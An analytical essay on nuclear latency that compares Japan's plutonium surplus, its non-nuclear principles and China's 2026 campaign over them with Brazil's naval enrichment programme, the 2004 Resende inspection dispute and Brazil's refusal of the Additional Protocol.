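Japan has no publicly known warhead design. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard, 2026) lists detonation, metallurgy and miniaturisation among the technologies that Japan hasn't fully mastered. But Prime Minister Eisaku Sato secretly explored a weapons capability from 1968 to 1970 while promoting a non-nuclear policy in public, according to *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles* (Kuramitsu, 2026). Officials studied the possibility again in 1995.

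According to Albessard, every known study of whether Japan should build the bomb found that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. He adds that nobody can prove that the top of the Japanese government had a coordinated strategy of latency. Observers who trust Japan will notice that it repeatedly decided against the bomb, while suspicious ones will notice that it kept considering it.

### A fuel plan that lost its reactors

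Japan imports nearly all its oil and gas, and after the oil crises of the 1970s it planned to get more energy from each tonne of uranium through a closed fuel cycle. Plutonium recovered by reprocessing spent fuel would power fast reactors, which can in principle produce more plutonium than they burn.

The fast reactors never came into wide use. Japan is now dismantling Monju, the larger of its two, and the smaller, Joyo, is awaiting regulatory approval to restart. The fallback was to burn MOX in ordinary reactors, but the 2011 Fukushima accident led Japan to shut down all 54 of its power reactors for a time. Only 15 of the 33 usable ones had restarted by February 2026, according to a Friends of the Earth Japan report cited by the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

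Demand is now tiny compared with the stock. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), four MOX-burning reactors are operating, but only Takahama has plans to load more plutonium, about 0.7 tonnes in the financial year ending in March 2027. At that rate Japan would need 63 years to use up what it has. The 21.7 tonnes held in Britain are the hardest to use, because Britain closed its MOX plant in 2011 and nobody there can currently turn the plutonium into fuel.

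This is good evidence that the surplus began innocently, because Japan signed the contracts and built the plants before the reactors meant to use the plutonium failed or closed. It is weaker evidence about why Japan continues reprocessing, but there is an ordinary civilian reason for that too. Power companies need somewhere to send spent fuel, and under a 1998 agreement with Aomori prefecture, the operator of the reprocessing plant there would have to remove the fuel already on site if the project failed. Cancelling reprocessing would leave several companies with full storage pools.

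### How Japan won American consent

Washington didn't accept Japan's plutonium program at first. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor supplied for peaceful use. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and pressed other countries to do the same. Japan was about to open a reprocessing plant at Tokai that used French technology. Much of the spent fuel came from uranium the United States had supplied, so the agreement then in force required Japan to get American approval to reprocess it.

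After months of argument, the two governments agreed in September 1977 to a trial in which Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel over two years. Japan postponed a plant that would have turned the plutonium into pure oxide. It later chose a process that mixes the plutonium solution with uranium first, so the end product is MOX powder. The Cabinet Office's accounts still list plutonium in this "co-conversion" process.

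For the next decade Japan had to ask Washington repeatedly for permission to reprocess. An agreement the two countries signed in 1987, in force from 1988, replaced this with advance consent, a long-term US permission to reprocess the material it covers. Kim and Hibbs (2015) report in *What the New U.S.–South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Means* that Washington gave this consent only after years of negotiation, and that Japan accepted wider controls and "onerous transparency conditions" in return. The agreement now continues automatically unless one side wants to change it. Washington can suspend its consent if it sees a serious increase in the risk of proliferation.

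According to Kim and Hibbs, American officials justify the permission by saying that Japan was already reprocessing in 1977, has always had a good non-proliferation record and doesn't border North Korea. The first reason is a bit circular, since Japan was reprocessing that year because the United States let it. But it has some merit, because it is much harder to make an ally close a working plant than to talk it out of building one, as South Korea, which had no such plant, has found.

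The alliance can't be the whole explanation, because Japan was just as much an ally in 1977 as in 1987. By 1987, though, Japan had run a plant under inspection and accepted American conditions on it. According to figures from Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, the US agreement covers about 150 of the 213 tonnes of plutonium in the country, most of it still inside spent fuel. No other supplier's agreement covers as much.

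The alliance probably made the bargain possible, though. American forces are based in Japan, and the United States promises to defend it, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Japan would risk losing that protection if it built a bomb against American wishes. The United States can tolerate a large plutonium stock partly because it has far more ways than China to punish its misuse.

### What Japan publishes

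Japan has published its plutonium holdings every year since 1994. Nine countries, including China, began talks that year on common guidelines for such reports, and Japan gives more detail than the guidelines require. It lists how much plutonium each power company holds at its reactors and how many kilograms are unaccounted for at each type of plant. Japan's inspectors also concentrate on the sensitive plants. In 2025 they spent 717 of their 1,954 person-days at three reprocessing facilities, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and the IAEA again reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful activities.

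The Cabinet Office also tabulates what the nine countries have reported for the end of 2024, and it lists China as "Unreported". China is asking for openness that it doesn't practise, though that doesn't make its questions about Japan wrong.

Japan also has a rule against holding plutonium without a specific purpose. In 2018 it added a policy of reducing the stock, and each year it asks the power companies to publish plans for using their plutonium. These rules are weaker than they sound, because they don't require a date for using the plutonium. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Announcement of Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026) covers about 3.6 tonnes, more than a third of the plutonium in the country. The agency intends to burn it in the Joyo reactor once that restarts, but the plan lists the amount to be used in each of the next three years as "undecided".

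The new reprocessing plant will also soon conflict with Japan's policy of reducing its plutonium stock. The Atomic Energy Commission expects the stock to fall to 43.7 tonnes in March 2027 and 43.6 a year later, then rise to as much as 45.0 tonnes in March 2029, an increase it calls temporary.

### Rokkasho

The new plant is at Rokkasho, in Aomori. Builders started in 1993 and meant to finish in 1997, but after repeated delays they now plan to finish by March 2027. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the operator then expects to extract the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year in the financial year starting April 2030. That annual output is more than four times what Takahama plans to use this year.

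Demand may recover. The government wants to replace up to five reactors by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s, according to a Japan Times article reposted in nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). But even if demand matched supply exactly, a large stock would remain. The operators say plutonium from Rokkasho will take about four years to reach a power station as fuel. At 3.2 tonnes a year, roughly 12.8 tonnes, or 1,600 significant quantities, would be in the pipeline for as long as the plant runs at that rate.

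A plant of this size also makes it harder for inspectors to account for all the material. They call any difference between the recorded and measured stock "material unaccounted for", and some of it is just powder and liquid stuck to the equipment. In 2025, when no reprocessing took place, the difference at Japan's reprocessing facilities was 3.2 kg.

It will be larger once fuel is moving. The IAEA's usual assumption for a reprocessing plant is a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through. For a full year at Rokkasho's planned rate:

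uncertainty = 0.01 × 3,200 kg = 32 kg

This is one standard deviation, and it equals four significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 106 kg, which is thirteen significant quantities. If they draw up the balance every month instead, the loss they can detect with the same odds falls to about 9 kg, close to the IAEA's goal. But somebody who removed a little each month could stay below that limit for a while.

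Japan has already had this trouble on a smaller scale. In 2003 the government disclosed that the Tokai plant's plutonium output over 25 years was 206 kg less than expected, then later recalculated the shortfall as 59 kg. There was no sign that anyone had taken the missing plutonium. Measurements alone can't settle whether someone has, so inspectors at these plants use radiation monitors in addition to the usual cameras and seals.

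The measurement problem may matter less for Japan than for a state with no plutonium stock. A government that has already declared nearly 10 tonnes gains little by diverting another 8 kg, unless it badly wants secrecy. The more obvious danger is that a future Japanese government withdraws from the NPT and openly takes the plutonium it has, which better instruments at Rokkasho wouldn't prevent.

### Beijing's case

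On 30 March 2026 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military newspaper, gave a full page to Japan's defence industry. EurAsian Times' *Japan Could Surpass U.S. & Russia With 5,500 Nuclear Warheads* (2026) quotes the newspaper as calling Japan's plutonium stock "astonishing" and warning that Japan could very quickly become a nuclear-armed state in all but name. The newspaper also accused Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which supplied Japan's forces in the Second World War, of rebuilding a war machine behind civilian cover.

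The campaign had begun by January, when two Chinese bodies, an arms control association and an institute linked to the state nuclear company, published a 30-page report on Japan's nuclear ambitions. They claimed Japan might already have made weapons-grade plutonium in secret. Huanqiu lists their ten recommendations, including closer IAEA inspection. In February the *People's Daily* cited the 44.4 tonnes of plutonium to defend new Chinese export controls on Japan, according to a summary by Chinascope.

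China made the argument formally in April, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan's Nuclear Armament* (2026), written for the NPT review conference. The ministry discusses Japan's intentions before turning to the plutonium. It cites Japan's secret wartime weapons research, a retired air force chief's 2013 book on how to build an arsenal, and a senior official's remark in December 2025 that Japan should have nuclear weapons. It then asks the IAEA to consider states' "words and actions" and inspect Japan more intensively, and asks Japan for a timetable to bring its plutonium supply into line with demand.

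That last request is reasonable, and close to what Japan's Atomic Energy Commission asks of the power companies. Other parts of the paper are sloppier. The ministry says Japan has an operational reprocessing plant and consistently produces more plutonium than it needs, but the Rokkasho plant hasn't opened and Japan recovered no plutonium in 2024 or 2025. The ministry clearly had the right figures, because a footnote lists how much plutonium is held in Japan, Britain and France. The ministry also complains about the release of treated water from Fukushima, which has nothing to do with weapons.

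Chinese officials' criticism of Japan grew harsher over the summer. In June a defence ministry spokesman called Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons "a real, rather than potential, threat" (China Military Online, *Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons has become a real threat*, 2026). In July another called it a red line (Xinhua, *China says Japan's nuclear ambition is "red line"*, 2026). Both mentioned Japan's 44.4 tonnes of plutonium.

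### The non-nuclear principles

Most of the Chinese statements respond to a debate inside Japan about its three non-nuclear principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, not to produce them and not to let them into the country. Sato announced these in 1967, and parliament adopted them in 1971 as national policy but not as law.

Japan's ban on bringing in nuclear weapons was looser than it seemed. Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and American ships may carry them. Kuramitsu describes a secret understanding from 1960 that let such ships pass through Japan without consultation, and another from 1969 that could have let the United States bring weapons back in an extreme emergency. Whether visiting ships carried nuclear weapons stopped being a practical issue in the early 1990s, when the United States removed them from its surface ships and attack submarines. The issue is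 returning because the United States plans to put a new nuclear cruise missile on attack submarines by about 2034, and those submarines would probably call at Japanese ports.

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, wrote a year earlier that Japan could continue to renounce its own nuclear weapons but that keeping American ones out wasn't realistic. On 11 November 2025 she declined to promise parliament that Japan's non-nuclear principles would survive a coming review of its security strategy. Her defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, has said since July 2026 that Japan should discuss nuclear policy without taboos.

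Japan's government is considering keeping its non-nuclear principles but making an exception that would let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026). It expects to decide by the end of the year. It may also remove a reference to the principles from its rules on arms exports, according to an Asahi newspaper report cited in Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026).

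Tokyo has said publicly that nothing fundamental is changing. After the outcry in November 2025, three senior ministers repeated that the government upholds the three non-nuclear principles. They pointed out that in 2010 an earlier government had already allowed for emergencies. Takaichi told parliament that she had not explicitly ordered a re-evaluation. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports that in October 2026 she again said Japan was upholding the principles but that there was still room to discuss the wording. On the plutonium, the Cabinet Office cites Japan's atomic energy law, which allows only peaceful use, and the IAEA's findings.

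A Chinese expert quoted in *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (Sun, 2026) saw the October remark as an attempt to hide Japan's real intentions. *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a column for the Chinese state news agency, treats an exception for American weapons as the easiest first step towards Japan going nuclear.

That argument has a gap, because an American missile on an American submarine needs no Japanese plutonium, and a Japan that trusts American protection has less reason to build a bomb. Albessard reads the debate more as an effort to strengthen the alliance than as a temptation to leave it, and Kuramitsu thinks a stronger American guarantee could reduce Japan's interest in its own weapons. China has good military reasons to dislike American nuclear missiles in Yokosuka, but they aren't evidence that Japan plans to make weapons from its 44 tonnes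 of plutonium.

The December 2025 remark is better evidence for Beijing, since the official was talking about Japanese weapons. But it came from one adviser speaking to journalists, and the government hasn't adopted the idea. Japanese voters are also an obstacle, though perhaps a weaker one than before. In an Asahi poll from August 2025, 69 per cent supported keeping the principles. A Nikkei poll that December, after the controversy had started, found 46 per cent for keeping them and 39 per cent for a review. The two newspapers may have asked different questions, so the drop could be smaller than it looks.

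### How much of the alarm is real?

Politics, rather than the amount of plutonium, explains why China became so much louder. Japan had 44.5 tonnes at the end of 2023 and 44.4 at the end of both 2024 and 2025, according to the Cabinet Office and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024*. On 7 November 2025 Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which under Japanese law could justify fighting. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, trace the Chinese campaign, which they call an attempt to smear Japan, to that remark.

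They may well be right, but the timing doesn't prove it. Takaichi refused to commit to the non-nuclear principles only four days later. Relations collapsed and new evidence about Japan's intentions appeared in the same week, so an observer who cared only about either one would have started complaining at about the same time.

China's complaints are propaganda by any ordinary meaning of the word. Chinese officials cite the worldwide total of Japan's plutonium though they know most of it is in Europe, and they describe an unfinished plant as operational. They have also brought up the plutonium in unrelated quarrels. At the July 2026 ASEAN meetings in Manila, the Chinese delegation answered Japanese criticism over Taiwan and the South China Sea partly by bringing up Japan's capacity to make thousands of warheads, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *中方揭批：日本核材料可制造数千枚核弹头* (2026). Kuramitsu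 had warned in March that Beijing might use the issue to deflect criticism of its own secretive nuclear build-up.

China's fear may still be real. It has long objected when Tokyo raises the idea of revising its non-nuclear principles, and so has South Korea, an American ally with no stake in Beijing's campaign. Both remember Japanese occupation. Hecker, who knows the Chinese nuclear programme well, told Sneider that nothing upsets the Chinese more than the prospect of a Japanese nuclear programme. Americans have encouraged the worry too. In 2016 Joe Biden, then vice-president, recalled telling Xi Jinping that Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight", a remark the January report quotes. Biden was probably exaggerating, since Hecker estimates it would take six months to two years, but it would be odd for Chinese planners to ignore such a statement from the government that knows Japan best.

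American acceptance may also reassure Beijing less than it once did. Albessard describes a growing debate in the United States over whether some allies should have their own bombs, and Sneider notes that President Trump has at times signalled that he might not object. For decades China could assume that Washington would try to stop a Japanese bomb for its own reasons. If that assumption fails, a Chinese analyst should raise the estimate of the risk even if Japan does nothing. The analyst would also have to consider that Japanese weapons would probably be aimed at Chinese cities, and would not be aimed at American ones.

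Most likely, Beijing has an old and fairly sincere fear that it plays up or down to suit its other quarrels with Tokyo. Its demand for more inspections doesn't show how sincere the fear is, since a frightened government and a cynical one would both make it. Its demand for a plutonium timetable is a better test. Japan could publish dates for using up its stock, and delay the Rokkasho reprocessing plant until those dates were realistic, without weakening its alliance with the United States. If Chinese officials still cited the thousands of warheads the stock could make, exactly as before, it would be hard to believe that the plutonium was what worried them. Japan's current plans, however, would add to the stock.

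## How did Brazil's enrichment programme come to be accepted?

Brazil enriches uranium with centrifuges its navy designed, refuses to sign the Additional Protocol, and in the 1980s dug a shaft for underground nuclear tests. Unlike Japan, it has never had a US promise to defend it with nuclear weapons. Brazil still kept its enrichment plant after a difficult year in 2004, which suggests that such a promise is not what makes a sensitive plant acceptable.

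Brazil is an imperfect test of the alliance explanation because it isn't an American adversary. It belongs to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a defence pact for the Americas, and in 2019 the United States named it a "major non-NATO ally", a status that helps with arms purchases but carries no promise of defence. Friendly relations probably helped Brazil in 2004. But Brazil already belonged to the Rio Treaty in the 1970s, when Washington tried hard to stop its nuclear programme, so something other than the treaty must explain why Washington later accepted it.

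### The military's secret programme

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil power reactors and the plants for a complete nuclear fuel cycle. The United States couldn't block the deal, but it persuaded West Germany to insist on inspections. Three years later Congress restricted nuclear exports to countries that didn't accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, which cut Brazil off from American supply. The German enrichment method didn't work in practice. Squassoni and Fite write in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil's military government responded in 1979 by starting a second programme, in secret and outside IAEA safeguards.

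Each armed service took a different route. The navy developed centrifuges, and the army worked on a graphite reactor, a type well suited to making plutonium. The air force tried enriching uranium with lasers. It also reportedly worked on weapon designs and dug a 300-metre-deep test shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon (Cirincione, 2004, *A Brief History of the Brazilian Nuclear Program*).

Only the navy succeeded. Its scientists built their first centrifuge in 1981 and had nine by 1984, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*. When the government announced the work in September 1987, the navy had reportedly made a few kilograms of uranium enriched to 1.2 per cent, less than most reactors need. Morrison quotes one researcher as saying that officials delayed the announcement so that Brazil could first smuggle in a West German precision lathe. In 1989 the authorities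 reported small amounts of uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

Cirincione doubts that Brazil ever had a dedicated weapons programme like those of Iraq and South Africa. He writes that the government and the military agreed only on acquiring the option to build weapons, which is hedging in Levite and Dalton's terms. In his account, they wanted a nuclear submarine and international standing at least as much.

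In August 2005 José Sarney, president from 1985 to 1990, said the military had tried to build a bomb and that he had ended the effort. A few weeks later José Luiz Santana, a former head of the nuclear energy commission, said the work had gone on until 1990. He also said the military had obtained enriched uranium from an unnamed source, which the government denied. Morrison cites a report that a congressional inquiry in 1990 found designs for two devices, one of 12 kilotons and one of 20 to 30 kilotons.

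On any of these accounts, Brazil came closer to a weapons programme than Japan is known to have since 1945. An outsider in 1989 had good reason to put the chance of a Brazilian weapons plan well above 1 per cent.

### How suspicion fell

Brazil kept the programme secret largely because of Argentina. Argentina's own covert programme was perhaps ten years ahead, and some analysts think Brazil's officers hoped that merely being able to match an Argentine bomb would deter one. Civilians replaced the generals in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and the rivalry weakened considerably. In 1988 Sarney's government took the Argentine president, Raúl Alfonsín, around the navy's enrichment plant at Aramar, in São Paulo state. The same year Brazil adopted a constitution that allows nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes.

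Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor de Mello, closed the Cachimbo site on 17 September 1990 and threw two shovelfuls of lime into the shaft for the cameras. A week later he told the United Nations that Brazil rejected all nuclear explosions, including "peaceful" ones. This closed a loophole, because the military had justified its work as research on explosives for civil uses such as digging canals, and the same devices could destroy a city. Collor's government also cut the funding. The navy's centrifuge programme survived, but the army's reactor project and the air force's laser project did not.

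In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants. They set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), with two members from each country on its governing commission. Plant operators record their nuclear material and report it through their national authority to ABACC, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most inspectors are specialists who work for their own country's nuclear bodies and join ABACC for a particular mission. They work much as IAEA inspectors do.

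Through ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency, Argentines inspect Brazil's nuclear plants. Argentina has the most to lose from a Brazilian bomb because it would be the first country threatened. Argentine engineers have also run an enrichment plant, so they know where something might be hidden. But both countries want to keep outsiders away from their technology, so ABACC may be easier to satisfy than an inspectorate with no plants to protect.

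The IAEA joined the arrangement in December 1991 through the Quadripartite Agreement, which Brazil, Argentina and ABACC also signed. It took effect in March 1994 and put all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA and ABACC are supposed to avoid duplicating each other's work, but the IAEA has to reach its own conclusions. Brazil would later rely on two other clauses, which limit the IAEA to requiring the minimum information it needs and oblige it to respect technological secrets.

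On 30 May 1994 Brazil brought into force the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, and in 1998 it joined the NPT.

Some of these steps were better evidence of peaceful intent than others. A government that planned to cheat could still have written the constitutional ban, which inspectors had no way to verify. It would have given up much more by ending two of the three military projects and letting a rival's inspectors into the plants. Brazil also hadn't broken a non-proliferation treaty, because it was outside the NPT when the secret programme ran and Tlatelolco did not yet bind it. It had hidden a programme, but it had not cheated on safeguards it had accepted.

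### The screens at Resende

The 2004 dispute was over an industrial enrichment plant at Resende, about 100 km from Rio de Janeiro. The state nuclear company, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), had hired the navy in 2000 to equip the plant with the navy's own centrifuges. When IAEA inspectors visited the unfinished plant in February and March 2004, they found that panels hid both the centrifuges' spinning rotors and their outer casings.

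Brazil said it was protecting a trade secret. The centrifuge rotors apparently float on electromagnetic bearings, and Brazilian officials claimed this made them 25 per cent more efficient than existing machines. They also worried that two hours' notice of an inspection would not give them time to cover the sensitive parts. The foreign ministry said in a statement published by Agência Brasil (2004), the state news agency, that the plant would enrich uranium only to 5 per cent and that inspectors could fully control the material. It added that ABACC had already accepted the proposed procedures, but this endorsement carried less weight because the IAEA was still refusing them.

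Critics suspected that Brazil was really hiding where the design came from. In December 1996 Brazilian police had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for the European enrichment company Urenco. Germany wanted him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (Milhollin and Palmer, 2004) cites evidence that he and others had also helped Brazil. If so, an inspector who saw the machines might recognise Urenco's work. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, was also rumoured to have helped, but Brazilian scientists called the rumours absurd. Using stolen blueprints would have been embarrassing, but it wouldn't show that Brazil wanted a bomb in 2004.

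The screens created a problem for inspectors. Brazil argued that inspectors could still measure everything entering and leaving the plant. Milhollin and Palmer replied that somebody could connect the centrifuges to a second, hidden supply of uranium. The plant would then make enriched uranium that never appeared in the accounts, and inspectors would think the machines were less efficient than they were. The IAEA had let the navy screen its pilot plant for years, but that plant was small. At an industrial plant, the ordinary discrepancies in the accounts could be large enough to hide a useful amount of uranium.

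Milhollin and Palmer's article, published in *Science* on 22 October 2004, also contained the estimate that most angered Brazil: that the plant could make enough uranium for five or six warheads a year. They assumed an output of 20,000 SWU a year and 16 kg of uranium at 93.5 per cent for each warhead, which takes about 3,500 SWU:

20,000 / 3,500 = 5.7 warheads a year

A capacity of 20,000 SWU is enough for 3.7 of the IAEA's significant quantities, which take about 5,400 SWU each. The estimate attributed all 20,000 SWU to the first cascade, but World Nuclear News' *Brazil increases uranium enrichment capacity* puts each cascade at 5,000 to 6,000, so the figure fits a module of four. The estimate also projected enough capacity for 26 to 31 warheads a year by 2010 and 53 to 63 by 2014, but Brazil had only three cascades running in 2012. The calculations were reasonable for the plant Brazil had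 announced, but Brazil built it very slowly.

### The compromise and Washington's response

President George W. Bush argued in a February 2004 speech that countries don't need enrichment to use nuclear energy. He wanted suppliers to sell the technology only to states that already had a working plant, and every state to sign the Additional Protocol. Brazil had neither a finished industrial plant nor an Additional Protocol. But when reporters in Brazil asked Secretary of State Colin Powell about Resende on 5 October, he said, "I view this as a matter between Brazil and the IAEA", and that he was confident the two would find a solution. Squassoni and Fite report that American officials supported Brazil's enrichment, citing its non-proliferation record and its democracy.

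Three IAEA officials made a preliminary visit on 19 October. Inspectors returned from 16 to 18 November and were reportedly satisfied. The terms are confidential, but reports from the time agree on the outline. The IAEA dropped its demand for unrestricted visual access, and Brazil made the panels smaller so that inspectors could see the pipes and valves. Brazil also accepted extra surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. Squassoni and Fite add that Brazil could keep the bearings of the first module covered but had to redesign the casings for later ones.

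This compromise was sensible because inspectors can look for a hidden supply of uranium by following the pipes that would carry it to the centrifuges, without seeing the centrifuges' bearings. They still can't easily judge how much a machine could enrich at full capacity. Squassoni and Fite note, though, that critics also fault the IAEA's standard method for centrifuge plants because it doesn't check the capacity of individual machines.

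### Did Brazil get a free pass?

Many American specialists thought the response was too soft, although few believed Brazil wanted a bomb. Wolfsthal and Williams (2004), in *Brazil Tests Bush Policies on Proliferation*, accused Bush of making an exception to his own policy and of looking at proliferation only "through the lens of bad actors". They thought Powell's answer undercut the IAEA while the agency was demanding openness from Iran. Cole Bucy, in The National Interest's *Iran and Brazil* (2004), expected Tehran to ask why Brazil was getting "a relatively free pass", since Iran had signed the Additional Protocol and Brazil refused to. Bucy pointed out that Washington's real reason for pressing Iran harder, Iran's hostility to the United States, was not relevant under the NPT.

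Brazil's foreign ministry called it unacceptable to compare Brazil with countries that had recently been caught in secret nuclear work. Brazil had been open about its enrichment plans since the early 1990s, and nobody had found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. In Squassoni and Fite's sympathetic summary, Brazilian diplomats also complained more generally that Brazil had joined the NPT on the understanding that it could keep and expand its fuel cycle, and that the countries that already had enrichment were now trying to change the rules.

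Brazil had a strong case when it defended its own conduct. Its secret programme had ended fourteen years earlier, and inspectors had been checking its declared material for ten. But the critics were right about the screens, because although a good record makes it less likely that a government is hiding a second supply of uranium, it doesn't help an inspector see behind a panel. Brazil didn't get a "free pass", since it had to give the inspectors a better view before it could start the plant. Washington's silence was the more unusual concession, because Bush's proposal would have been grounds for opposing any new plant, however well inspected.

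### A shortage rather than a surplus

Resende started production in 2009 and made 730 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent that year, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Brazil*. This took about 3,900 SWU, less than is needed for one significant quantity. INB opened the tenth cascade in November 2022 and plans 30 more. Brazil has two working reactors, Angra 1 and Angra 2, and an unfinished third. The calculations in the table use an assumed requirement for each of 105,000 SWU a year per 1,000 megawatts, the rate for a typical large reactor.

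| Reactor or plant | SWU a year |
|---|---|
| Angra 1 needs (609 megawatts) | 64,000 |
| Angra 2 needs (1,275 megawatts) | 134,000 |
| Angra 3 would need (1,340 megawatts) | 141,000 |
| Resende now, ten cascades | 50,000–60,000 |
| Resende with 30 more cascades of the same size | 200,000–240,000 |

Resende can therefore supply roughly 25 to 30 per cent of what the two working reactors need. The World Nuclear Association says it can meet about 70 per cent of Angra 1's needs, slightly less than these ratings imply. The Rio Times' *Brazil’s Push for Uranium Enrichment* puts the figure at only 40 per cent. Either way, Brazil buys most of its enrichment abroad. In 2025 INB hired a Russian company to convert and enrich 275 tonnes of Brazilian uranium concentrate, and an agreement signed in June 2026 will increase Russia's processing by 25 per cent, according to Petronotícias' *Rússia assina acordo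 para aumentar processamento de urânio do Brasil em 25%*.

Resende therefore has no surplus capacity today, because it is too small to meet the needs of Brazil's reactors. If Brazil reconfigured it to make weapons-grade uranium, as critics feared in 2004, it could still produce nine to eleven significant quantities a year.

The economic case for the plant was also weak. Morrison reports estimates that making fuel at home would save Brazil $10 million to $12 million a year, against a construction cost of $180 million. Brazil wanted the prestige and independence of making its own fuel, and the chance to export it. It has made one small export deal, to supply four tonnes of enriched uranium oxide for an Argentine reactor. Brasil de Fato's *Lula defende enriquecimento e exportação de urânio para fins pacíficos* (2026) reports that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva backed further exports for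 peaceful use during a visit to Aramar in August 2026.

A real surplus could appear later. Forty cascades would meet only 60 to 70 per cent of the needs of three reactors, but up to 120 per cent of the needs of two. Work on Angra 3, the third reactor, has been stopped since 2023, and in July 2026 the government's energy council again did not decide whether to finish it. If Brazil expands Resende and abandons Angra 3, it could have as much as 40,000 SWU a year to spare. The reason would be much the same as for Japan's excess plutonium.

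### Why Brazil refuses the Additional Protocol

In 2004 a Brazilian diplomat said that the protocol's wider inspections were unnecessary for an open democracy with a strong record of compliance. Other officials have tied the issue to disarmament. Around the time he first won the presidency, Lula complained that the NPT left Brazil holding a slingshot while others had cannon. Brazil's 2008 National Defence Strategy made the link official policy by ruling out any further NPT restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states make progress in disarming. The navy's wish to keep inspectors away from its technology is probably at least as important as either argument.

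Because Brazil has refused an additional protocol, the IAEA can't draw its broader conclusion about the country. The protocol would require Brazil to declare where it makes centrifuges and let inspectors visit. The navy makes them at Aramar, and a secret enrichment plant would need a supply of them. The navy has built such a plant before, so an outsider could reasonably want access to centrifuge production more than a closer look at Resende.

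The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree common rules for nuclear trade, has allowed for Brazil's position. In 2011 it decided that a country buying enrichment or reprocessing technology should have an Additional Protocol in force. Until then, the country can instead have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that includes a regional system of accounting for nuclear material. This alternative was written to accommodate ABACC, though the rule doesn't name it. Brazil and Argentina both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a stricter rule.

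The exception keeps Brazil eligible to buy but doesn't require anyone to sell to it. It also treats ABACC as a substitute for the protocol. ABACC's Argentine inspectors are a good check on the material Brazil declares, but they don't have the protocol's wider powers to look for undeclared material.

Brazil has kept this position while staying independent of Washington. In June 2026 it sent nobody to an American seminar on nuclear cooperation in Buenos Aires, which ten other Latin American and Caribbean countries attended. *Brasil evita seminário sobre energia nuclear apesar de convite do governo Trump* (Della Coletta, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry blamed short notice. In September Brazil's nuclear regulator signed cooperation agreements with its American and Russian counterparts in the same week, according to Petronotícias' *ANSN assina acordos com EUA e Rússia para ampliar cooperação*.

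Some Brazilians still talk about building a bomb. A petition to allow it collected nearly 21,000 signatures, enough for the Senate to consider it. In 2025 a minister declined to rule out nuclear weapons in the future, according to Army Recognition's *Brazilian minister does not rule out developing nuclear weapons*. Neither has become policy, and a bomb would require changing the constitution. But China used similar remarks by one adviser in Tokyo as evidence in a campaign against Japan. Brazil has no powerful neighbour with a reason to start such a campaign, and it has not faced one.

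### Fuel for a submarine

The navy still wants the nuclear-powered submarine it began working towards in 1979. The World Nuclear Association says Aramar is meant to supply fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent uranium-235, though it reportedly enriches only to 5 per cent now. Making such fuel takes most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. The fuel is also hard to inspect, because navies keep their fuel designs secret and a submarine may be at sea for months.

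Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement allows Brazil to use nuclear material in a submarine under special procedures instead of normal safeguards. Brazil must promise that the material won't go into weapons while the procedures apply, and must agree the details with the IAEA. Brazil asked to start talks in December 2021 and submitted a proposal in May 2022. The IAEA answered with its own outline that autumn. By November 2024, according to the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024), Brazil, the IAEA and ABACC were still working out how to check the fuel without revealing classified information. Inspectors had begun verifying the design of a prototype reactor on land, using a procedure the three had tested there that September.

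The IAEA's director general will send any final arrangement to the agency's board. Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact with Britain and the United States, wants such arrangements to cover the whole life of a programme. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement to the board published by its embassy in Vienna, Australia also opposed any parallel process outside the IAEA secretariat. It has an interest in the outcome because it needs an arrangement of its own.

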